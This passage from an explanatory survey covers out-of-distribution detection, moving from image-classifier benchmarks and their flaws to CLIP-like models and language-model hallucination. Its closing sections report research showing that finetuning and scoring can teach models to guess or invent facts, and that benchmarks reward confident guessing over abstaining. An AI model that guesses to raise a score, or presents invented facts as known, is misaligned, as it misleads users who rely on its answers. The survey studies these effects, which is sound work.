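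Changing the training alone can have a similar effect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. The table gives a few of the averages over all detectors and eight OOD collections, from the paper's supplement. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels, and TorchVision 2 combines CutMix with several other ways of raising accuracy.

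| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (strongest version) | 54.6% | 0.706 | 73.2% |
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 0.891 | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 | 40.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 | 62.9% |

More accurate networks tend to be better at detection, but only up to the accuracy of the original network. Above that, the correlation is slightly negative and so weak (−0.08) that accuracy barely predicts detection performance. The training method matters more. Training with CutMix or TorchVision 2 compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

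*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports results on CIFAR-10 with Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. Accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the energy score's average AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.835.

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its causes. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, the pairing of network and detector for 21%, and the choice of detector alone for only 7%. The best detector therefore depends on the network. ReAct, ASH and a related method called SCALE performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop such methods.

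A method's ranking can depend on how it is implemented in software. GRAM, a 2020 method that detects unusual correlations between features in several layers, is among the worst post-hoc methods in OpenOOD's ImageNet results, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.617, but Krumpl and colleagues rank it second overall. Their implementation follows the original method more closely, although their wider range of networks and test images may also have helped.

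In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on smaller image collections. They grouped the OOD data into near, middle and far by its distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, an image-text model. On convolutional networks, the energy score and maximum logit were strongest for near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features were strongest at greater distances. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the strongest scores were mostly those that measure how much of a feature vector cannot be reconstructed from the usual directions.

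They then tried to predict which detectors would work well on a new network from measurements of its neural collapse, without using any OOD images. For each network, the predictor picked about eight of the 22 scores. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and applied it to another. The table shows the gap, in their measure of detection error, between the best score the predictor picked and the best of all 22.

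| Choice of detector | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score, used everywhere | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random list of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted list | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predictor works here, but much of its advantage over a single score comes from having eight guesses, and a user would still have to choose among them. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted list did no better than a random one.

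### Outlier exposure on larger problems

Outlier exposure has the best near-OOD results in the OpenOOD table. In Wang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, it raised average AUROC from 0.934 to a near-perfect 0.986, with softmax confidence as the score. But it made detection worse in their larger set of tests, for which they trained ResNet-50 networks. These tests covered new ImageNet classes, unfamiliar types of bird, car and aircraft, and distorted or redrawn versions of ImageNet pictures. With the maximum logit as the score, average AUROC was 0.827 for ordinary training, 0.789 for outlier exposure with photographs of scenes, and 0.715 for outlier exposure with 15 million varied photographs from the internet.

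With scenes as the outliers, detection of new ImageNet classes improved slightly, from 0.803 to 0.824 on the easier half and from 0.751 to 0.756 on the harder half. The large losses were on birds and altered pictures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between the training outliers and the test images. Detection got worse as this distance grew, in both the small and the large tests. The 300,000 outliers commonly used with CIFAR-10 are close to the usual test collections, and replacing them with the internet photographs made detection on CIFAR-10 worse too. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their outliers for CIFAR-100 resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD collections, and outlier exposure did best on near-OOD images but did worse than rotation prediction on far-OOD ones. Good results with outlier exposure are therefore weak evidence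 that it will detect unfamiliar inputs that nobody thought to collect.

### Test images that contain known objects

Many images in OOD test collections are not OOD. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common collections for ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Collection | Images with a known object |
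|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some test classes overlap with ImageNet classes, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the picture happens to contain a known object. The "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues found that logit scores do no better than chance on striped textures, perhaps partly because a confident "zebra" could be the right answer.

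Suppose a perfect detector treats the images of known objects in SSB-hard like any other familiar picture. It would rank the 58.4% of images that are truly unfamiliar correctly every time and the other 41.6% at chance, so its AUROC would be $0.584 + 0.416 \times 0.5$, or 0.79, and its FPR95 would be about 40%. SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD collections for ImageNet in OpenOOD, so even with a perfect score on the other, this detector would average about 0.90. Part of the gap between today's 0.78 and a perfect score therefore comes from a fault in the test.

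The fault also hides differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known objects from their sample of Species, FPR95 for a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. Better networks are affected most, because they are more likely to recognize a known object in the background.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid the problem, and checked each of its 5,879 images by hand. ImageNet-OOD, the collection of new classes that Li and colleagues used, is also hand-picked and has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). But not every user would choose the same rule for what counts as "clean". Bitterwolf and colleagues exclude a picture if any known object is visible, so a photograph of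 a flying fox in front of some oranges counts as familiar, even though someone relying on the classifier might still want a warning about the flying fox.

The same problem affects object detection, in which a system locates several objects in one picture. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that up to 13% of the objects in widely used OOD test sets belong to known classes. They conclude that these errors contribute to the high false positive rates in published results.

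### Mixed shifts and leaked answers

An OOD collection usually differs from the training data in more than its classes. Its images may come from other cameras or websites, and a detector can score well by picking up those differences instead of the new classes. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older collections whose images have artifacts so obvious that detection becomes trivial, but Wang and colleagues include one of them, LSUN-R, in their CIFAR-10 average.

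Benchmarks also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift, so the same reaction to a drawing of a dog lowers its score in one benchmark and raises it in another. Zhang and colleagues count distorted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of known ImageNet classes as familiar. Including them lowers the AUROC of softmax confidence on near-OOD images from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods lose more than ten points. Wang and colleagues instead count distorted and redrawn pictures as something to detect. In their test, the maximum logit separates redrawn pictures from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.867.

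Some published results are too high because researchers trained the method or chose its settings using the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues list the original ODIN experiments among these. When they tune ODIN on separate validation images, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.829, below the 0.880 of the softmax confidence it was meant to improve. Leakage may not fully explain why ODIN does worse than in the original experiments, since the networks and test images also changed. Zhang and colleagues' precaution is weaker for ImageNet, where the validation images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies test images.

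### Medical images

In 2025, Gutbrod and colleagues introduced OpenMIBOOD, which applies the OpenOOD approach to medical imaging. It covers three medical fields with 14 datasets, divided into covariate-shifted familiar images, near-OOD images and far-OOD images. The researchers tested 24 post-hoc methods and concluded that findings from everyday photographs do not apply to medical images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD. They also cite a medical study by Bungert and colleagues in which no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure. Both results can be right because the second study also counted the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. A hospital would first need to decide whether it wants to catch only unfamiliar images or also mistakes on familiar ones, then test detectors on its own network and its own kinds of scan.

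### What a score means in use

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR95 is 60%, within the range of averages that Krumpl and colleagues found (about 40% to 73%).

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 OOD inputs | 40 | 60 |
| 9,900 familiar inputs | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the 535 alarms, 40 are genuine, or about one in thirteen. Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work for a modest gain in safety, because the detector lowers the OOD share of accepted inputs only from 1% to 0.63%.

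A better detector would catch more OOD inputs, but the same threshold would still produce 495 false alarms. Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would raise 595 alarms, five out of six of them false. Accepting 99% of familiar inputs would cut the false alarms to 99, but the detector would miss more OOD inputs. If 20% of the inputs were OOD, the original detector would catch 800 of them and raise 400 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms would be correct. Changing the share of OOD inputs in this way doesn't change AUROC or FPR95.

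Benchmarks also assume that nobody is trying to fool the system, and detectors are vulnerable to deliberate changes to the input.

### What learning theory rules out

Better detectors and cleaner tests can't remove every difficulty. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learning algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed. The algorithm sees only labeled familiar examples. It must produce a detector $h$ that names the class of each familiar input and flags everything else. If a share $\alpha$ of future inputs is OOD, the detector's error is

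$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ is its error on OOD ones. Detection is learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error possible for the type of detector it can produce. This has to hold for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration, and for every $\alpha$.

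Without restrictions on the OOD distribution, no algorithm can do this. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all future inputs are OOD. If the OOD inputs all lie above 1, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors. If they all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the best detector flags that interval and has an error of 10%, because it wrongly flags a fifth of the familiar inputs. Accepting the interval would give an error of 50%.

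The training examples are the same in both worlds, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing whether to accept or flag the interval. If it accepts the interval, it fails in the second world, and if it flags the interval, it performs worse than it needs to in the first. Adding more examples of familiar inputs would not help. The clogged rain gauge is a real case of this kind of overlap, because it reads zero just as a working gauge does on a dry day.

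Zhang and colleagues' definition of OOD rules out overlap between the familiar and OOD distributions, but this doesn't guarantee that a detector can separate them. A detector of limited complexity can't draw every possible boundary, so for some pairs of distributions it has to reject some familiar inputs or accept some OOD ones. Which choice is better depends on the OOD distribution, and the training data contain no information about that distribution.

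Fang and colleagues prove that detection becomes learnable under stronger restrictions. In one case, the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap, and the family of detectors is rich enough to draw the boundaries between them. Digital images are finite in number, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR's small size, so this result is of little practical help. In another case, familiar and OOD inputs together spread over a known, bounded region without being too dense or too sparse anywhere, and some available detector separates them perfectly. The OOD inputs then can't all fall in one small area that the detector gets wrong.

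These theorems show that a detector's success always depends on some assumption about the OOD inputs, whether or not its designers state it. The assumption is visible in outlier exposure, where designers choose the outliers, but harder to see in a distance score, where it is implicit in the choice of features. Because the theorems concern guarantees, they don't predict failure on any particular task, and the OOD images people encounter in practice may be far easier than the worst case.

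### Scoring failures instead

Because "different from the training data" is hard to define, researchers could instead test whether detectors catch the classifier's mistakes, whatever their cause. Jaeger and colleagues proposed this change, and Guérin and colleagues also argue for it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), saying that a safety monitor should discard wrong predictions. They found that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, since the monitor that was best at spotting OOD inputs was not reliably the best at catching errors.

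The deployment example supports them. If the classifier is 76% accurate on familiar inputs, like the original ResNet-50, it makes about 2,400 mistakes on the 9,900 familiar inputs and at most 100 on the OOD ones. A detector that flags only OOD inputs misses nearly all the errors.

Which method performs best also depends on the choice of target. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores separate correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones, and how well they separate each group from OOD images. The table shows AUROC.

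| Score | Right vs. wrong answers | Right answers vs. OOD | Wrong answers vs. OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM responds to unfamiliar images but does not help predict which familiar images the classifier will get wrong. Softmax confidence is low for many of those misclassified images, but it often fails to distinguish them from OOD images. An OOD benchmark penalizes this failure, even though the system would be right to abstain in both cases.

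Zhang and colleagues test for covariate shift with a mixture of ordinary and altered ImageNet pictures, on which the classifier is only 54% accurate. A detector that flags many of the altered pictures does badly on their test, but it may be preventing many wrong answers.

Failure detection has its own weakness, because its results depend on the mix of inputs. When a test has few OOD images, a method's score depends mostly on catching ordinary mistakes. Catching new objects matters more as the share of OOD images grows, so the designer's choice of mix can determine which method scores best. Failure detection also counts every mistake equally, although an answer about an object the system has never seen may do much more harm than confusing two breeds of dog. It is still the more relevant test for a system whose answers people will act on, except for types of input that nobody has validated,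 such as the hospital scans mentioned earlier. Measuring the two abilities separately, as Krumpl and colleagues did, lets users weight each one by the mix of inputs and the harm they expect.

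## Unfamiliar inputs in image-text models and language models

The makers of a cat-dog classifier can list every picture it trained on. Larger models learn from huge collections of web pages and pictures that their developers mostly don't publish, so outsiders usually can't check whether a given photograph, or one much like it, was in the training data. This makes it very hard to apply the definition of an unfamiliar input as one "drawn from a different distribution than the training data". Researchers use other definitions instead, one for models that link images and text and another for language models.

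### When "familiar" means "on the user's list"

Most OOD research on image-text models uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar feature vectors. A user can turn it into a classifier by typing in class names, without further training.

Miyai and colleagues argue that the older definitions of OOD don't fit a model like CLIP, because its training data has no bearing on what the user wants the model to reject. Under the newer definition, an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user named. If the user types "cat" and "dog", a photograph of an airplane is OOD, even though CLIP was almost certainly trained on many images of airplanes.

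This makes part of the problem easier. A network trained only on cats and dogs is unlikely to learn features for wings, but CLIP had to learn such features to match pictures with captions. The new definition doesn't cover images unlike those CLIP was trained on, however. If a hospital enters the names of two rare tissue disorders and shows CLIP a slide of one of them, the slide counts as in-distribution because its class is on the list. Yet CLIP may never have trained on anything similar, and its answer may be worthless.

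### Comparing an image with words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, describe how the classifier works. The text network turns each class name into a vector $t_k$, usually from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and the image network turns the picture into a vector $v$. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

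where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors align and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is the softmax function again, with similarities to words in place of logits.

Maximum concept matching (MCM), a 2022 method, uses the largest of these probabilities as its detection score. It needs no training images, only the names of the known classes. Miyai and colleagues call it a crucial baseline for later work.

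MCM depends only on the gaps between similarities, a weakness it shares with softmax confidence. Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat". With $\tau = 0.01$, its score is 0.998. A picture of an airplane with similarities of 0.20 and 0.14 gets the same score, although it matches both words less well. A long list of varied classes makes such a high score less likely for an unknown object, because the object will often resemble several classes about equally.

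Negative labels address the problem by giving the image other words to match. NegLabel, from 2024, searches a large vocabulary for words whose vectors lie far from those of the known classes. In its basic form, its score is the share of the total similarity that belongs to the known classes:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(v,\,n_j)/\tau}}$$

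Here $n_1, \dots, n_M$ are the vectors of the negative labels. If "airplane" is one of them and the airplane picture has a similarity of 0.27 to it, the score drops from 1 (its value with no negative labels) to about 0.001. Even without the exact word, the score drops to 0.12 if the list contains only "vehicle", with a similarity of 0.22.

Negative labels are a form of outlier exposure in words, so they too rely on a guess about what will turn up. The earliest method of this kind, which Fort and colleagues tried in 2021, gave CLIP the names of the actual OOD classes. As Miyai and colleagues point out, nobody has those names in a real application. Later methods obtain the words in other ways:

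- ZOC generates candidate names from the test image itself, but its generator may not produce useful candidates when there are many known classes.
- EOE asks a language model for suggestions, for example for three categories that look like a horse.
- AdaNeg adjusts its negative labels during use, drawing on OOD images that it has already encountered.

NegLabel favors words far in meaning from the known classes, which probably helps least with near-OOD images. If "dog" is a known class, the list may well leave out "wolf", the word that best matches a picture of a wolf. EOE tries to fill this gap by asking for the names of lookalikes.

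According to Miyai and colleagues, the papers introducing LSN and NegPrompt found that simply adding "not", as in "not a photo of a dog", fails to capture what sets OOD images apart. Both methods instead learn their negative phrases from a few labeled images of the known classes. CLIPN trains a second text network for "no" on about three million captioned images.

Other methods use parts of the image. GL-MCM adds a score for local regions to the score for the whole image. LoCoOp treats the background regions of familiar images as outliers and trains the class phrases not to match them, so it needs no separate set of outlier images.

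### How hard the tests are

Miyai and colleagues report that CLIP scores around 99% on some older tests of recognizing whether an image belongs to a single normal class, which use CIFAR and a 30-class subset of ImageNet. They give this as one reason why research on that task has nearly stopped. The objects in these datasets are common on the web, so the scores don't measure how well CLIP would handle objects that rarely appear there.

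The usual test with many classes uses ImageNet as the familiar data and iNaturalist, SUN (a collection of scenes), Textures and Places as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected samples from Places and Textures and found that many of the images showed an object from an ImageNet class. This contradicts the CLIP survey by Li and colleagues, which describes all four collections as rigorously filtered to remove those classes.

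Miyai and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the OOD images in this test may be easy to detect because they differ so much in meaning from ImageNet's classes. Both complaints can be true of different images in the same collection. Newer tests, such as ImageNet-X, which Noda and colleagues introduced in 2025, split ImageNet itself, so that the known and unknown classes come from the same source and can be close in meaning. Its companions, ImageNet-FS-X and Wilds-FS-X, also change how the familiar images look, so a detector has to accept a known object in an unusual style while rejecting an unknown object.

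A test is also easier if the detector has information about the unknown classes in advance. The image-text model that rejected most of the new objects in the 2026 Fi-ImageNet-1k test was given their names, so its result is best read as showing what CLIP-like models can do when someone has correctly guessed the names of the unknown classes.

### A fluent answer about something unknown

A language model has no list of classes, and almost any text is a valid input. Its characteristic failure is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

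The wording of this question is ordinary. The training data contain countless questions about birthdays, and only the fact is missing. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) therefore define an unfamiliar query by how badly the pretrained model answers it after seeing a few solved examples. For trivia questions, they sample 12 answers and count the wrong ones. This works for research, but it requires the correct answer, so it can't detect unfamiliar queries when the model is in use.

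Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection. In finetuning, or post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads models to produce false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier of true and false statements. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. A test draws half of its statements from the true training distribution $p$ and half at random from $E$. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model's probability for it, $\hat{p}$, is above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

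$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probabilities that $p$ and $\hat{p}$ give to the statements above the threshold. It measures miscalibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining.

The bound follows from counting the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Twice its error rate equals the share of false text that falls above the threshold plus the share of true text that falls below it.

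1. Every error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so the first share can't exceed the probability that the model gives to those errors.
2. The second share is at most the total probability that the model itself puts below the threshold, plus $\delta$. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, since each has a probability of no more than $1/|E|$, and errors account for the rest.

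Adding the two steps gives the model's total probability of generating an error, plus the two correction terms.

Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. No classifier can do much better than guessing for people whose birthdays never appear in the training data, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is near 0.5 and the bound puts the rate of false statements near 1.

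The share of facts that appear only once in a sample is a standard estimate of how much the sample has missed. The earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) used this idea to bound the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts.

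Hallucination therefore results from fitting the distribution of text and is not inevitable in language models. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would be a poor model of text. Finetuning can make a model say "I don't know" more often, if something inside the model distinguishes the facts it has learned from those it hasn't.

### Features for known and unknown names

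In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A direction's activation measures how strongly it is present, and many directions correspond to something a person can name.

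The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. For each direction $j$ and each type of name $t$, they compared how often the direction was active on known and unknown names, and scored the direction by its worst type:

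$$s_j = \min_t \left(f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}\right)$$

A direction that worked only for films would score poorly. The same search, with the sign reversed, found unknown-name directions. The best directions of both kinds were in the middle layers, and each was active almost exclusively on its own group of names. The known-name direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name direction responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

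A direction can track familiarity without affecting the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues tested for an effect by adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it processed questions about 100 unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline to answer almost every time. It also made the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals became much rarer.

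They also found that the unknown-name direction works partly by reducing how much certain attention heads attend to the name, even when the name is a known one. These heads normally retrieve facts from the name and carry them forward to the answer.

The autoencoders came from the pretrained model, but the directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Finetuning seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to a new behavior. The link is imperfect, because the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names when asked directly whether it was sure it knew them. The added directions were also about twice the size of the activations, and their effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments therefore show that these directions can cause refusals, but they provide less evidence about how much the directions contribute in ordinary use.

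### How a half-familiar name leads to an invented answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The model declines to answer by default. Features that push towards "I can't answer" are active for almost any question, and features for known names and known answers suppress them.

When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, its known-name features suppress its refusal features, and it answers "basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize, nothing suppresses the refusal features, so it declines to answer. This resembles the familiarity hypothesis for image classifiers, since the refusal depends on missing signs of familiarity and not on anything the model has detected about Batkin.

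The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently answered that he plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features had a similar effect.

The known-name features can respond to a name even when the model lacks the fact being asked for, because recognizing a name is easier than knowing a particular fact about its owner. They then suppress the refusal, and the model answers without the fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher.

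When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model refused again, as expected if the explanation is right. A half-familiar name is thus more dangerous than a completely unfamiliar one. The answer is also likely to sound plausible, because the model has some relevant information, such as Karpathy's field.

Unexpectedly, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, whereas the corresponding change in Gemma did produce refusals about a famous player. The models may differ, or the methods may isolate different things. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions.

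A July 2026 preprint, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, examines the same distinction in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It measures the models' activations before they begin an answer about an athlete, city, writer or musician, and it treats familiarity with the name and reliability of the facts as separate questions. This separation matters in cases like the Karpathy example, where a detector of unfamiliar names would have let the question through.

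### What finetuning teaches a model to do when it doesn't know

A signal of unfamiliarity doesn't determine what a model will do with it. Kang and colleagues propose that this depends mostly on a small part of the finetuning data, the examples whose answers the pretrained model didn't know. The model can't learn a general rule for getting these right, but it can still reduce its loss on them by learning which kind of answer they usually have. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" for all of them:

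$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward for example $i$. A finetuned language model should therefore drift towards the optimal constant solution from the 2023 study by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, but calculated over only the unfamiliar examples rather than all the training data.

They tested this by finetuning two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. For the first copy, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

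With trivia questions, they compared three sets of finetuning data:

| Target answers in finetuning | Behavior on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer for every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned at random | No change with unfamiliarity |

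The third version is a control with as many examples of abstention as the second, so the number of such examples can't explain the result. The result depends on whether the abstentions coincide with the questions that this particular model can't answer. The first version implies that even perfectly accurate finetuning data can teach a model to invent answers if the model doesn't already have the facts.

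Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, gave similar results. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. With four options, a random guess scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering was better than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained.

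For long answers such as biographies, developers often can't check every claim, so they train a second model, the reward model, to score the answers. This model also receives unfamiliar inputs, and Kang and colleagues showed that its scores for unfamiliar claims drift towards the scores of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those examples were all true, it gives unfamiliar claims high scores, and the language model then learns to invent details. They found that scores that are too high do more harm than ones that are too low. Reward models trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar claims led to more factual biographies and plot summaries.

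The experiments used one fairly small model from 2023, and the question-answering tests had short answers. Applying the method also takes some work, because the set of unfamiliar examples differs between pretrained models. A developer who reuses another model's finetuning data can't assume that the examples answered with "I don't know" are the ones unfamiliar to the new model.

### Measuring uncertainty from the answers and from the inside

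One way to detect a guess is to ask again. Kalai and colleagues note that inconsistency among a model's answers to related questions can help detect hallucinations. Semantic entropy turns this inconsistency into a single number. The detector samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, usually by checking whether each one implies the other. If $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

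$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} P(c) \log P(c)$$

The grouping is needed because a model can express one fact in many ways. Entropy computed over the strings "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would be high, but their semantic entropy is zero because they share one meaning. The three different birthdays for Adam Kalai form three groups, so their semantic entropy is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three samples.

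Like an ensemble, semantic entropy detects only disagreement between answers. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. An even split between the two would give an entropy of 0.69, high enough to suggest that the answers were unreliable. If it had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero even though the answer was wrong. The method also needs several complete answers to every question, which multiplies the computation required.

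A probe needs to read the model's internal activations only once, before the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions in chat models' activations that predict mistakes, excluding questions the models declined to answer. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best direction separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same direction is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

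An AUROC of 0.732 is well above chance, but a system that relied on this probe alone would miss many errors or reject many correct answers. Unlike the known-name directions, which detect unfamiliar names, the probe predicts errors, which can also occur with familiar names.

There is limited evidence that such signals carry over to new topics. The known-name and unknown-name directions work for players, films, cities and songs, but Ferrando and colleagues chose them for doing well on all four. They also tested the directions on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name directions were active more often on these titles, but songs were already one of the four types. Ferrando and colleagues warn that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts. The tests don't show that the same directions would detect an unfamiliar legal argument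 or a medical case unlike any in the training data.

### Tests that reward guessing

Even when a model has a good internal signal, its score may not improve if it abstains. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

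Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher. If it deducted one point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60 and the second would score about 40.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests keep penalizing models for declining to answer, because developers optimize their models for the main tests.

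This part of their argument, about incentives, is harder to test than the theorem. A developer can penalize wrong answers in training whatever the public tests reward, as the reinforcement-learning experiment with Llama 2 did on a small scale. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, claims that evaluations make hallucinations persist, but accepts that they don't directly cause them.

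Some newer tests count abstentions separately. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that declined whenever it lacked the answer would score zero. An undated article on the website Live in the Future gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all models from the first half of 2026. These figures are secondhand, but they differ widely even though all three models were among the strongest of their time.

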